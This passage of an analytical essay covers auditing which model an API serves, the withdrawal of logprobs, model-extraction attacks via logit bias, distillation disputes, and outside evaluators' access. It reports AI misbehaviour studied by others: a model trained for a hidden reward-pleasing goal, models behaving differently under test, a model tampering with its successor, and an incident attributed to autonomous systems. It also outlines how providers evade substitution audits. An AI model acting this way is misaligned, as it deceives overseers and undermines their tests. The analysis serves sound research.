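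Monitoring an API may also miss changes to the product that most people use. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with a modified system prompt. xAI blamed two of them on rogue employees and one on a bad update. An hourly check of xAI's API might not have detected any of them, because the chatbot on X has its own instructions.

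Providers could also adapt to the test by recognizing the monitoring requests and continuing to answer them from the old model, or by refusing requests for very short outputs. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API. The researchers don't know whether this was related to monitoring. Requests that look more like ordinary traffic would be harder to single out but would cost more.

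### Comparing text alone

Most endpoints return only text, but customers can still test them by comparing two collections of replies to the same prompts. Gao and colleagues generate one collection from a trusted copy of the model and get the other from the endpoint. They count the positions where two replies have the same token or character, then compare the average for pairs from the same collection with the average for pairs from different collections.

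Suppose the trusted copy gives "the red car" and "the red bus", while the endpoint gives "my old car" and "my old bus". The two replies within each collection have the same word in two positions. Replies from different collections match in 0.5 positions on average. The test statistic adds the two averages within collections and subtracts twice the average between them, which gives 2 + 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 3. It would be close to zero if both collections came from the same model.

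In simulations with about ten replies to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting an altered model. The alterations were watermarks, which hide a statistical pattern in the text, and several degrees of quantization, which stores the weights in fewer bits. The test was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit versions of a model. It detected every swap between different models, except that it sometimes missed swaps within the Llama family.

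In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 Llama endpoints from nine companies. An endpoint passed if its text matched that of either the full-precision or the 16-bit version of the model. Eleven failed: all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon's, two of Groq's and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. Each audit cost less than a dollar. One of the three researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The team disclosed this and said it had shared nothing with the providers before publication.

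A failure means that the text differs, not necessarily that the company swapped the model. Perplexity's endpoint differed from the published Llama 3 8B about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo does, but its replies also varied unusually little. When continuing a passage about a book of interviews, it dated the book to 1988 in all three published samples, while the reference model gave 1981 in one, 1990 in another and no date in the third. A low temperature setting could reduce variation like this even if the endpoint were serving the right weights.

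### When the provider is trying to cheat

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examined how a provider could hide a model substitution. One effective method was to serve a quantized copy of the same model. Text classifiers can tell different models apart with about 98% accuracy, but they did no better than guessing between a model and its quantized copy. Another was to use the substitute for only some replies. When it produced only one reply in five, the test from Gao and colleagues flagged the provider about as rarely as it would flag an honest one.

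Asking the model who it is doesn't help much, because a provider can instruct it to give another name. Well-known benchmark questions don't help much either, because a provider could recognize them and send them to the genuine model. Checking for an exact match with the output of a known copy also fails, even when the server always chooses the most likely token. Cai and colleagues tried this on two models with 100 prompts and never got the same text from the commercial APIs as from their own copies.

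Cai and colleagues considered logprobs the strongest evidence available from software but not accurate enough, because the values differed between graphics cards and between programs. Their result conflicts less with that of Chauvin and colleagues than it seems to, because they compared different machines. Chauvin and colleagues compared an endpoint with its own past, which cancels out constant differences in equipment. For closed models, detecting a change is therefore easier than identifying the model. Detecting a change requires only the endpoint's own history, but identifying the model requires a trusted reference, and outsiders have no copy of a model such as GPT-5 to run.

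Cai and colleagues prefer a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that can certify which program and weights it is running. A customer could then verify that the model is the promised one without seeing its weights. On one graphics card handling 64 requests at a time, using the environment reduced the card's output by less than 3%. But the provider has to install it, so it can't expose a provider that refuses.

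### Honest differences and partial substitution

Honest providers run the same model with different temperatures, repetition penalties and system prompts, often without documenting them. A test that treats every difference as a model swap will wrongly flag some of these providers. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, builds on the observation that such settings shift all of an endpoint's replies a little, while a partial substitution leaves most replies unchanged and makes a few very unusual.

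The test needs the weights of the claimed model, which it uses to measure how surprising each reply is. The surprise of a token is its logprob with the sign reversed. For a whole reply, the score is:

z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

The auditor first finds the temperature at which all the replies' scores center on zero, which accounts for most of the effect of the provider's settings. The auditor then counts the replies with z above 3, which the claimed model would rarely write, and compares that count with the counts from honest configurations.

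On 26 endpoints that the company classed as honest, the test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When a tenth of 200 replies came from another model, the test had at least a 69% chance of detecting the substitution in 13 of 16 set-ups. In the main comparison, the test from Gao and colleagues never detected a substitution of this size after the company had adjusted it to tolerate honest settings.

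One of the three weaker results suggests that serving settings can hide a substitution as well as make it look as if one has occurred. Under ordinary user conditions, the substitute was the previous release of the claimed model, and it supplied one reply in four. The test detected the substitution only 7% of the time when those replies came from the developer's own platform, but 98% of the time when they came from another provider.

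*AgentProv* (2026) compares which software tools a model chooses to call in a set of test situations. It does not use prose, on the grounds that a new system prompt can make an honest provider's text look like another model's. It distinguished all 630 pairs of checkpoints in its evaluation, which is good evidence of sensitivity but not of a low false-alarm rate.

### Resellers of closed models

A reseller's version of a closed model can be checked against the official API. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied what it calls shadow APIs, services that sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini without documenting where they get it. Many of their customers live in countries where the official services are unavailable. The study found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers, 116 of which had been accepted at peer-reviewed venues.

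A study tested eight models at each of three services between September and December 2025. Its main tool, LLMmap, sends a model test questions and compares the answers with those of known models to find the closest match. Eleven of the 24 endpoints, or 46%, matched a model other than the advertised one. Chance is unlikely to explain this, since LLMmap correctly identified all eight official endpoints and, in a controlled test, wrongly flagged about 3% of endpoints that served the advertised model.

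Some of the 11 mismatches are more suspicious than others. Four endpoints matched a small open model from a different developer, including two sold as GPT-5 that resembled GLM-4-9B. The other seven matched a relative of the advertised model. One of these, sold as GPT-5-mini, matched the larger GPT-5, a swap that would normally cost the reseller money.

The GPT-5 results are also puzzling, because those two endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official one on a hard mathematics competition, much closer than expected for a 9-billion-parameter model. LLMmap can return only models on its list, so a mismatch is better evidence that something differs than of which model the reseller is running. Zhang and colleagues say that a match supports a backend's identity but doesn't prove it or establish the operator's intent.

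Even a correct match doesn't guarantee that a service performs as well as the official version. All three services' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the real model, but they scored about 37% on a medical exam where the official version scored 84%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had switched off or reduced the model's reasoning to save money.

Resellers' versions scored both higher and lower than the official models on harmfulness. Under one attack designed to get around the model's refusals, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 out of 1, while the resellers' versions scored about 0.67. Under another attack, one reseller's GPT-5-mini scored 0.04 and the official version scored 0.02. The scoring also requires a valid answer, which a model with less reasoning may have failed to produce, so the lower Gemini scores don't show that the resellers' versions were safer. A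 researcher who tested only those versions would have underestimated how easily the official Gemini model could be made to cause harm.

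## What companies closed and what it cost

The cheapest and most sensitive checks for changes in a closed model depend on logprobs, which the leading companies have been withdrawing. They did this partly in response to the research on hidden sizes and output matrices, but other causes probably mattered more.

### The first restrictions

Until 2023, a customer could submit a passage to OpenAI's API and get the model's probability for each word in it. OpenAI then blocked the combination of settings that allowed this, so the API returned logprobs only for words the model generated. Carlini and colleagues cite the change as an example of a common kind of defence. It also made some research harder. If a model assigns a very high probability to the exact wording of an obscure paragraph, it was probably trained on that paragraph, and logprobs for submitted text were the direct way to check.

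Carlini and colleagues had the idea for their method in 2020 but saw no interesting use for it until October 2023, when they realized it would work on commercial models. They had a proof of concept in November, and in December they began privately notifying every service they knew to be vulnerable, as well as several others in case a variant worked there. After the standard 90 days, Google changed its API, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. The team published its paper later that month.

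The researchers tested only the five OpenAI models for which they had advance permission, left the two GPT-3.5 sizes out of the paper and deleted all the data from the extraction. They probably got permission more easily because nine of the 14 worked at Google DeepMind and one worked at OpenAI. A company might refuse if researchers it didn't know asked to extract its weights.

Finlayson and colleagues were studying the same weakness during those 90 days. They collected outputs from GPT-3.5 Turbo between 1 and 19 February 2024, before OpenAI's change, and published their estimate of its hidden size. This supports Carlini and colleagues' argument that others would find such a simple weakness whether or not they reported it. The agreement to withhold the GPT-3.5 sizes covered only Carlini's team. The case for withholding them has since weakened. Carlini's team published ada's size because OpenAI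 had retired the model, and OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for its chat endpoint, gives 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for one of the two GPT-3.5 models.

Google and OpenAI both limited requests that combined logit bias with logprobs. From March 2024, OpenAI returned logprobs calculated before the customer's bias was applied. It emailed some customers about this but apparently made no public announcement, and at least one independent researcher found out when their experiments stopped working. Anthropic didn't need to make a change because it had never offered logit bias.

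### Logprobs in newer models

The 2024 changes left ordinary logprobs in place, but at OpenAI they became scarcer as reasoning models arrived. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user says that no reasoning model had returned them since o1-preview, released in September 2024. In 2025, Microsoft, which also serves OpenAI's models, listed logprobs and logit bias as unsupported on the reasoning models.

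Logprobs had partly returned by early 2026, when users in two other threads, *GPT-5.1/5.2* and *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, were getting them from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 with reasoning turned off. Requests for more than one alternative token sometimes caused server errors. These were probably a fault rather than a policy, since GPT-5.4 later returned 20 alternatives without trouble.

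OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, doesn't support logprobs or custom temperature and top-p values. For the whole GPT-6 family, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove logprobs from their requests unless reasoning is off. Customers can't turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, but they can in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which implies that these three still return logprobs with reasoning off.

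Google introduced logprobs for Gemini on Vertex AI in July 2025, then withdrew them for its 3.X models. Preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro returned logprobs until requests suddenly began to fail, according to users in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*. Another user asked on Google's forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, whether this was a bug. The reply was that it was "WAI" (working as intended) and that logprobs "are no longer returned for 3.X models". They still worked on the older Gemini 2.5 Flash.

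Anthropic lets customers use requests written for OpenAI's API with Claude, but its *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists logprobs and logit bias among the ignored settings. Anthropic also has no embedding model of its own, and mentions Voyage AI as one provider of embeddings.

The table shows the position in December 2026.

| Models | Logprobs | Logit bias | Tokenizer | Text embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
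| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | Unclear | Counting endpoint; public library for older models | Yes, from separate models |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | With reasoning off | Unclear | Counting endpoint; public library for older models | Yes, from separate models |
| Claude | No | No | Counting endpoint | No |
| Gemini 3.X | No | Unclear | Counting endpoint; accounts differ on whether the vocabulary is public | Yes, from separate models |

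OpenAI's reference page still describes logit bias but warns that support varies by model, so it's unclear which models accept it. It's also unclear whether Gemini 3.X accepts logit bias, which Google offered in 2023. The table leaves out the newest releases because OpenAI's guide doesn't list GPT-6.2 Astra and the reply on Google's forum doesn't mention Gemini 4.

According to the early 2026 paper that inferred number formats from 20 logprobs, no current frontier model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic still exposed logprobs. That claim was too strong even then, because GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned them with reasoning off. It is now closer to true for each company's strongest documented models, but OpenAI still seems to offer logprobs on three models in its current family.

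They blamed the withdrawal on known security weaknesses. That may be part of the reason, but at OpenAI, whether a model returns logprobs depends on whether it reasons, and a company worried mainly about extraction would be unlikely to leave them on three current models. Logprobs are also less informative after reasoning. Suppose a model sorting news headlines first writes that a story is mainly about music. It will then give the answer "Art" a probability near 100%, even if it might have reached "Sports" on a second attempt. Google's decision is harder to explain this way because its preview models had been returning logprobs. The reply on its forum gave no reason.

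Model retirements have reduced the supply further. OpenAI set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4.1 nano, four of the eight OpenAI models in the study of number formats.

### What customers lost

The complaints on the companies' forums are mostly about confidence scores. The user who started the *GPT-5.1/5.2* thread wanted logprobs as a lightweight signal of how far to trust a classification. The user who lost logprobs on Gemini 3 was also running a classifier. In the GPT-5 thread, a customer asked whether there was any other way to score confidence.

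One substitute for logprobs is to ask the same question many times and count the answers, but this is expensive. The standard error of an estimate from n replies is √(0.97 × 0.03 / n) if the true probability of "Art" is 97%, so it takes about 290 replies to reduce the error to one percentage point. A single reply with logprobs would have given the probability directly. For a reasoning model, repeating the question at least measures something useful, because each reply includes a fresh attempt at the reasoning.

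Customers have also lost some control over randomness. Claude 4.7 and later models return an error for any temperature below 1, at least through the OpenAI-compatible interface. OpenAI has deprecated the seed, a setting meant to make repeated requests give the same result. Both changes make it harder to repeat an experiment exactly, though it is unclear whether security played a part in either.

### Weighing the defences

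Carlini and colleagues proposed several defences against attacks that recover a model's width and output matrix. Each defence takes something away from customers or adds costs for the company.

| Defence | What it blocks | What users or the company lose |
|---|---|---|
| Remove logit bias | All the published extraction methods | Fine control over which words the model uses |
| Replace it with a list of banned tokens | The same methods | Every use except banning tokens |
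| Forbid logit bias and logprobs together | The cheapest methods, raising the cost about tenfold | Experiments and products that need both at once |
| Add noise to the logits | Extraction, if there is enough noise | Accuracy of the scores |
| Limit biased requests for each prompt | Collecting enough scores to measure the width | Some heavy legitimate use, and some privacy |
| Change the model's last layers | The algebra behind the methods | Computing power, or the cost of training a new model |

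Removing logit bias is the most reliable API change, but customers use logit bias to keep output in a required format, and researchers have used it to imitate the effects of fine-tuning. A list of banned tokens seems a good compromise for customers who only want to keep certain words out of replies, though it can't be used to make a word slightly more likely.

A tiny amount of noise is enough to hide a model's number format. Hiding the output matrix takes more, and Carlini and colleagues ran only preliminary experiments on how much. Some customers would hardly notice moderate noise. If a model gives one answer a probability of 90% and another 10%, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each logit would typically move the first figure to somewhere between 89% and 91%. That wouldn't matter to a customer who sends every answer below 80% to a human reviewer. But the same noise could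 hide the small shifts that reveal a change to the model.

A company that limits biased requests can't base the limit on the model's real width, because the limit would then reveal the width. It would also have to record everyone's requests and pool the records across accounts, which creates a privacy risk. Carlini and colleagues are wary of detecting malicious requests automatically, because earlier detectors often proved vulnerable. Google has limited logprobs more bluntly, with a daily maximum. A user in *Get logprobs at output token level* reached it after three calls and called the feature unusable.

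The architectural defence in the paper would split the last step into two, with a nonlinear function between them, so that the outputs no longer lie in a small subspace. However, the final matrix would need more columns than the vocabulary has tokens. For gpt-oss-120b, it would have over 40 billion weights, about 70 times as many as the present output matrix.

Finlayson and colleagues point instead to existing designs that avoid the bottleneck, such as models that read and write bytes. A byte has 256 possible values, fewer than the thousands of entries in a typical hidden state, so such a model outputs too few scores to reveal the hidden state's width. These designs could also solve other problems that come with large vocabularies, but a company would have to train a new model to adopt one.

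A company can disguise the width of an existing model with much less effort, by adding extra columns to the output matrix and filling the matching entries of the hidden state with random numbers. Carlini and colleagues used this method to make GPT-2 Small, which is 768 wide, look 1,024 wide. The extra columns are too weak to change the predictions customers get by much, but an outside auditor who measured the width would get the wrong number.

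OpenAI uses a similarly low-overhead defence against eavesdroppers who study the size of encrypted packets. By default, it adds random characters to replies that it streams piece by piece, which evens out the packet sizes. The padding uses a little extra bandwidth, and customers who trust their network can turn it off.

Finlayson and colleagues see "no obvious fix" that wouldn't either make the API much less useful or require a very different model. They accept that removing logit bias would stop the leak, but object that it would make the API less useful. They suggest that companies might prefer to keep the leak as a feature, since it lets customers detect changes to a model and lets auditors check which model produced an output without seeing its weights. A competitor who learns the hidden size can't use it to rebuild the model or improve its own.

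This argument is strong for the hidden size. Carlini and colleagues also saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the last layer, although they thought it might help with other attacks. The argument is weaker for full lists of probabilities. Finlayson and colleagues say making these easier to collect is unlikely to do much harm, because model copying and prompt recovery were already known threats. But cost often keeps a known threat from being practical, and their technique made the lists much cheaper to get.

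The 2024 restriction was a reasonable quick fix. It removed the cheapest form of extraction and left most customers' ordinary uses of both settings intact. Withdrawing logprobs altogether hurts customers much more and has little effect on the commercial threat companies now talk about most.

### Why probabilities help a copying model

Full probabilities contain more information per word than text alone. In the toy example from the start, where "sofa" had a probability of 0.245, the reply shows only that the model wrote "mat" this time. The full list also shows that "sofa" was a good alternative and "moon" a poor one.

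The training formulas show the difference. Let pᵢ be the original model's probability for token i and qᵢ the copy's. Training on text lowers this quantity for the token that the original chose:

−log q(chosen token)

Training on the full list lowers a weighted sum over all the tokens:

−(p₁ log q₁ + p₂ log q₂ + … + pᵥ log qᵥ)

If the original draws its tokens from the full distribution, the first quantity equals the second on average, so training on text has the same average effect but with much more random noise. Estimating the 0.245 for "sofa" from text with a standard error of one percentage point would take about 1,850 draws from the same prompt, while the list contains the exact number. If the server samples with top-p, the text used to train a copy may never include "moon" in this position.

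In practice, nobody needs to measure every probability that way, because a copy trained on millions of different sentences can apply what it learns from one to others. The lists are also awkward to use if the two models have different vocabularies, because the scores refer to different tokens. For mathematics or programming, a long worked solution is valuable even without the probability of each word. So logprobs can make distillation more efficient, but withholding them doesn't prevent it.

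### The dispute over Chinese models

In March 2024, Carlini and colleagues thought that stealing or distilling a model would generally cost at least as much as training one's own. The US government now treats distillation as a serious threat. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (The Next Web, 2026).

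*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. They have a point about the technique, since OpenAI's reference page mentions its own distillation product, for which customers can store a model's replies, and in July OpenAI released a small voice model that it described as distilled. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models, so the dispute is mainly about permission and scale.

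There appears to be no public evidence that the six companies used logprobs, text embeddings or tokenizers to copy chat models. They are reportedly accused of training on American models' outputs, and ordinary replies would be enough for that. Anthropic currently offers neither logprobs nor embeddings, as the table of current interfaces shows, so it is very unlikely that Claude was copied this way. This is harder to rule out for OpenAI's models, because some of them have returned up to 20 logprobs per token. A copier could have collected these along with the text, but nothing public shows that anyone did. In the clearest published case of copying through an auxiliary endpoint, Tamber and colleagues copied embedding models.

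If the copying did rely on ordinary replies, withdrawing logprobs would do little to stop it. The companies would have to control who gets replies and how many, or show less of the model's reasoning. Full reasoning would probably be more useful for training a copy than a few logprobs, because it shows how the model reached its answer. Companies already restrict some of it. In 2025, Microsoft limited access even to summaries of the reasoning from OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

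It is also unclear how much distillation has helped the Chinese companies. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Each account comes from sources close to a different side. Better evidence would have to come from the American companies' usage logs or the Chinese companies' training data, and both are private.

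## Whether outside safety researchers should rely on these leaks

Withdrawing logprobs does little to stop distillation, but it takes something away from people outside the companies, including those who study whether the models are safe. Finlayson and colleagues, who suggested keeping the leak as a feature, warned that closing it might remove "interfaces with valuable and safe use cases". Applied to safety research, their argument has four premises:

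1. Outsiders can't judge a model's safety from its text alone.
2. The leaks give them what the text doesn't.
3. The leaks do little harm.
4. Outsiders have no better way to get the same information.

### What text alone can't show

Most outside testing consists of sending prompts to a model and reading the replies. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that a serious audit needs more than this black-box access. They compared it with white-box access, which lets an auditor retrain the model and see its weights and activations (the numbers it computes in each layer), and with outside-the-box access to material such as training data, code, documentation and the company's own test results. Token probabilities count as grey-box access, a limited view of the model's inner workings.

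Suppose a model refuses all of 1,000 requests for help with a weapon. It may not know the answer, it may know and reliably refuse, or the testers may have missed the wording that works. Testers who see only the replies can't easily tell which is true. An auditor with the weights can fine-tune the model to stop refusing, then check whether it can answer.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) reports a small Anthropic experiment on how much access matters. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a secret goal, pleasing the scoring models used in its training even where this made its answers worse. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the goal. The three teams with the weights and training data found it, while the fourth, which could only send prompts, did not. The experiment is at best suggestive, because only one team was limited to prompts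 and some of the successful teams' clues also came from talking to the model.

More recent arguments focus on the period before a model is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists three problems with testing only the final version shortly before release. A model may do damage inside the company long before then, for example by tampering with its successor. Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. And a model may recognize a test and behave differently in it. Apollo, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, argues that final tests couldn't have caught an incident this year involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the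 incident as an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems. Apollo was trying to become an embedded evaluator at the time, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but its reasoning doesn't depend on who does the evaluating.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that outside evaluators often have limited model access, limited information and little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means.

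The first premise therefore seems right. But what outsiders lack is mostly internals and records, and the leaks would have to supply those.

### What evaluators need and what the interfaces gave

The table compares some questions that matter for safety with the closest thing that the published work on interfaces has produced.

| Question | What an evaluator would want | Closest result from the interfaces |
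|---|---|---|
| Does the model have a hidden aim or ability? | Activations, and weights to retrain | The last weight matrix of two retired models, up to a change of coordinates |
| Did training reward bad behaviour? | Training data, reward records, checkpoints | Rough proportions of the tokenizer's training text |
| Would the company notice bad behaviour? | Monitoring logs and incident reports | Nothing |
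| What has the model been told to do? | The system prompt | Partial reconstructions, mostly on open models |
| How likely is a given answer? | Logprobs | Logprobs, where the company offers them |
| Is this still the model that evaluators tested? | A record of versions | Shifts in logprobs, with no stated cause |

Apollo and Casper et al. care most about the first three rows, and the interfaces reveal almost nothing about them. None of the published results provides a closed model's inner-layer activations, its training records or evidence about its aims. Knowing the hidden size, the best-known of the leaked facts, doesn't answer any of the six questions.

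Anthropic apparently agrees that architecture is a low priority. In October 2026 it gave staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, nearly the same access as its own risk team, but excluded information about its models' architecture. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese account, gives the company's reasons: architectural details are especially damaging if they leak, and they usually have little bearing on risk. Anthropic also has commercial reasons to keep its designs secret, so its opinion isn't neutral. It allows exceptions, with explicit internal approval, when the architecture matters to the assessment. One plausible exception is a design that lets a model reason at length in its hidden states instead of in text. Evaluators could no longer follow that reasoning by reading it, and knowing the model's hidden size wouldn't tell them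 it had such a design.

Size could matter for regulation. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common approximation for this is:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A model with 100 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would take about 9 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations to train, just under the threshold. If the parameter estimate were too low by a fifth, the true figure would be over the threshold. Outside estimates of closed models' sizes are far less accurate than that, and outsiders don't know the number of tokens either. So they can't use a leaked width to determine whether a borderline model falls under the rule. The largest models are probably so far above the threshold that outsiders can classify them without a leak.

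### What logprobs are good for

Logprobs are the strongest part of the case, because some safety measurements are much easier with them.

One use is checking whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model is well calibrated if answers with a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 included such a test on multiple-choice exam questions. Before the final stages of training, the model's probabilities differed from its accuracy by less than one percentage point on average. The final stages made the model more useful and better behaved, but they also widened the gap to about seven points. Researchers need the probabilities to measure this, because a model can choose the same letter with a probability of 60% or 99%.

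Logprobs also help with rare outputs. The probability of a whole reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is the sum of their logprobs. If a harmful three-token reply has token probabilities of 1%, 50% and 20%, then:

0.01 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.001

A tester who saw only text would need about 3,000 replies for a 95% chance of seeing one that has a probability of about one in 1,000. For a reply with a probability of one in a million, the tester would need about 3 million. Such rare replies still matter, because a service that handles a billion requests a day would produce the one-in-a-million reply about 1,000 times daily if every request carried the same risk.

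In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic estimated how likely each of a set of test queries was to produce a bad behaviour, and looked at how the highest of these probabilities grew as they added queries. The growth was regular enough for them to forecast behaviour on up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. A company can do this before release because it has full access to its model, but an outsider would find it far harder without logprobs.

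Even with logprobs, commercial APIs support only part of this work. They return at most a few likely tokens at each step, so a dangerous but unlikely token may not be listed. Since 2023, OpenAI's customers haven't been able to submit their own reply and get its probability. A harmful instruction can also be worded in thousands of ways, and the logprobs for one wording give the probability of that wording only.

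Logprobs are an advertised feature, and the leak came from combining them with logit bias. A company can block that combination and still return logprobs, as OpenAI began doing in March 2024. Researchers who want calibration data can therefore argue for keeping logprobs even if the leak is closed.

Detecting changes is the other real contribution. Safety test results apply to the version tested, and a silent update could make them out of date. Outsiders who monitor an endpoint's logprobs know when to repeat their tests.

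### Why harmless leaks tend to be uninformative

Finlayson and colleagues argued that a rival gains little from learning a model's hidden size. Carlini and colleagues were more worried, because although they recovered only a small part of the model, this made it slightly less of a black box and might help with later attacks. They were also surprised that anyone could steal any weights from a production model, and feared that someone might extend the method to get more.

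Published follow-up work so far supports the calmer view, since most of it has been on signatures, number formats and prompt recovery rather than on extracting the earlier layers. This is only weak reassurance, because anyone who found a way to extract more of a model for profit would have no reason to publish it.

The more serious difficulty is that the second and third premises are in tension. Casper and colleagues want white-box access partly because it allows stronger attacks, which auditors use to find weaknesses. Criminals could use the same attacks. A public leak gives both groups the same information, so a leak that revealed enough of a model's internals for a real audit would also be dangerous, while leaking the hidden size seems harmless mainly because it reveals so little.

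Change detection largely avoids this problem, because knowing that an endpoint's model changed last Tuesday helps an auditor but is of little use to a thief. Leaks that expose other customers are at the opposite extreme, and the case for keeping interfaces open has to exclude them. Providers should not leave a shared cache or a recoverable document open to strangers for the sake of research.

### Structured access on paper

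The fourth premise, that outsiders have no better way in, was more plausible in 2024 than it is now.

Toby Shevlane described the main alternative in *Structured Access* (2022). A developer lets people use a powerful model remotely, usually through the cloud, and controls what they can do with it, instead of releasing the model or keeping it entirely to itself. The developer also has to stop users from bypassing the controls by modifying or reverse-engineering the model. By that standard, an API that revealed a model's width and part of its weights was a faulty example of structured access.

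Shevlane was mostly concerned with preventing misuse. In 2023, Benjamin Bucknall and Robert Trager examined researchers' needs in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*. They reviewed the kinds of access used in published safety research and interviewed researchers about what they lacked. They found that insufficient access often limited the work, but needs varied greatly between fields. Someone testing for bias might need only ordinary replies, while someone studying how a model represents a concept needs its activations. Bucknall and Trager recommended separate research APIs that would give approved researchers more access than ordinary customers have.

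Leading companies have instead started to give a few outside evaluators internal access. In early 2026, as part of a pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised "employee-like access" for embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same.

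### The arrangements of late 2026

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company doesn't publish all its safety information because some could help malicious users and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Evaluators are supposed to see this material and publish reasoned conclusions about it.

Anthropic has three levels of access for evaluators. At the lowest, Anthropic decides what they see and must approve what they publish. At the middle level, they see more and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require them to remove certain categories of information. The top level adds employee-like access on similar publication terms, and only METR has it.

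A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies model behaviour, and Goodfire is a company that specializes in interpreting models' internals. The table also includes SecureBio, a biosecurity group that reviews Anthropic's risk reports.

| Evaluator and company | What they see | Limits on publication |
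|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff have internal tools and systems, but no customer data, legally privileged material or, normally, architecture | Anthropic can't block a report, but can cut set categories |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Material for targeted reviews | Anthropic must approve |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff have four months with selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems | OpenAI can request cuts of confidential material |
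| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI can request cuts and delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Staff have six weeks with a handful of models, their raw reasoning and selected alignment tests | As above, and no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire will also publish findings |

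This access is much closer to what Casper and colleagues asked for than anything the interfaces have leaked. METR can look at how a model behaved during training, and Goodfire can examine activations. Neither could get that information from a customer's logprobs.

OpenAI's terms are narrower than Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether they get anything beyond the agreed material. Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and its full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

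Assessors' access to employees is another concern. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to OpenAI employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said employees "help you find your blind spots". If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

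Under Apollo's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo also can publish what OpenAI employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. OpenAI can't require Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency".

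Most researchers are not part of these access arrangements. The two arrangements that say how many people take part include six from METR and six from Apollo, and METR's other staff are kept separate from the team at Anthropic. A university group studying chatbots in a small language, or a journalist checking a claim about a chatbot, has the same access as any other customer. For them the fourth premise is still largely true, though the interfaces they can use won't provide internals or training records.

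### Evidence that readers can't see

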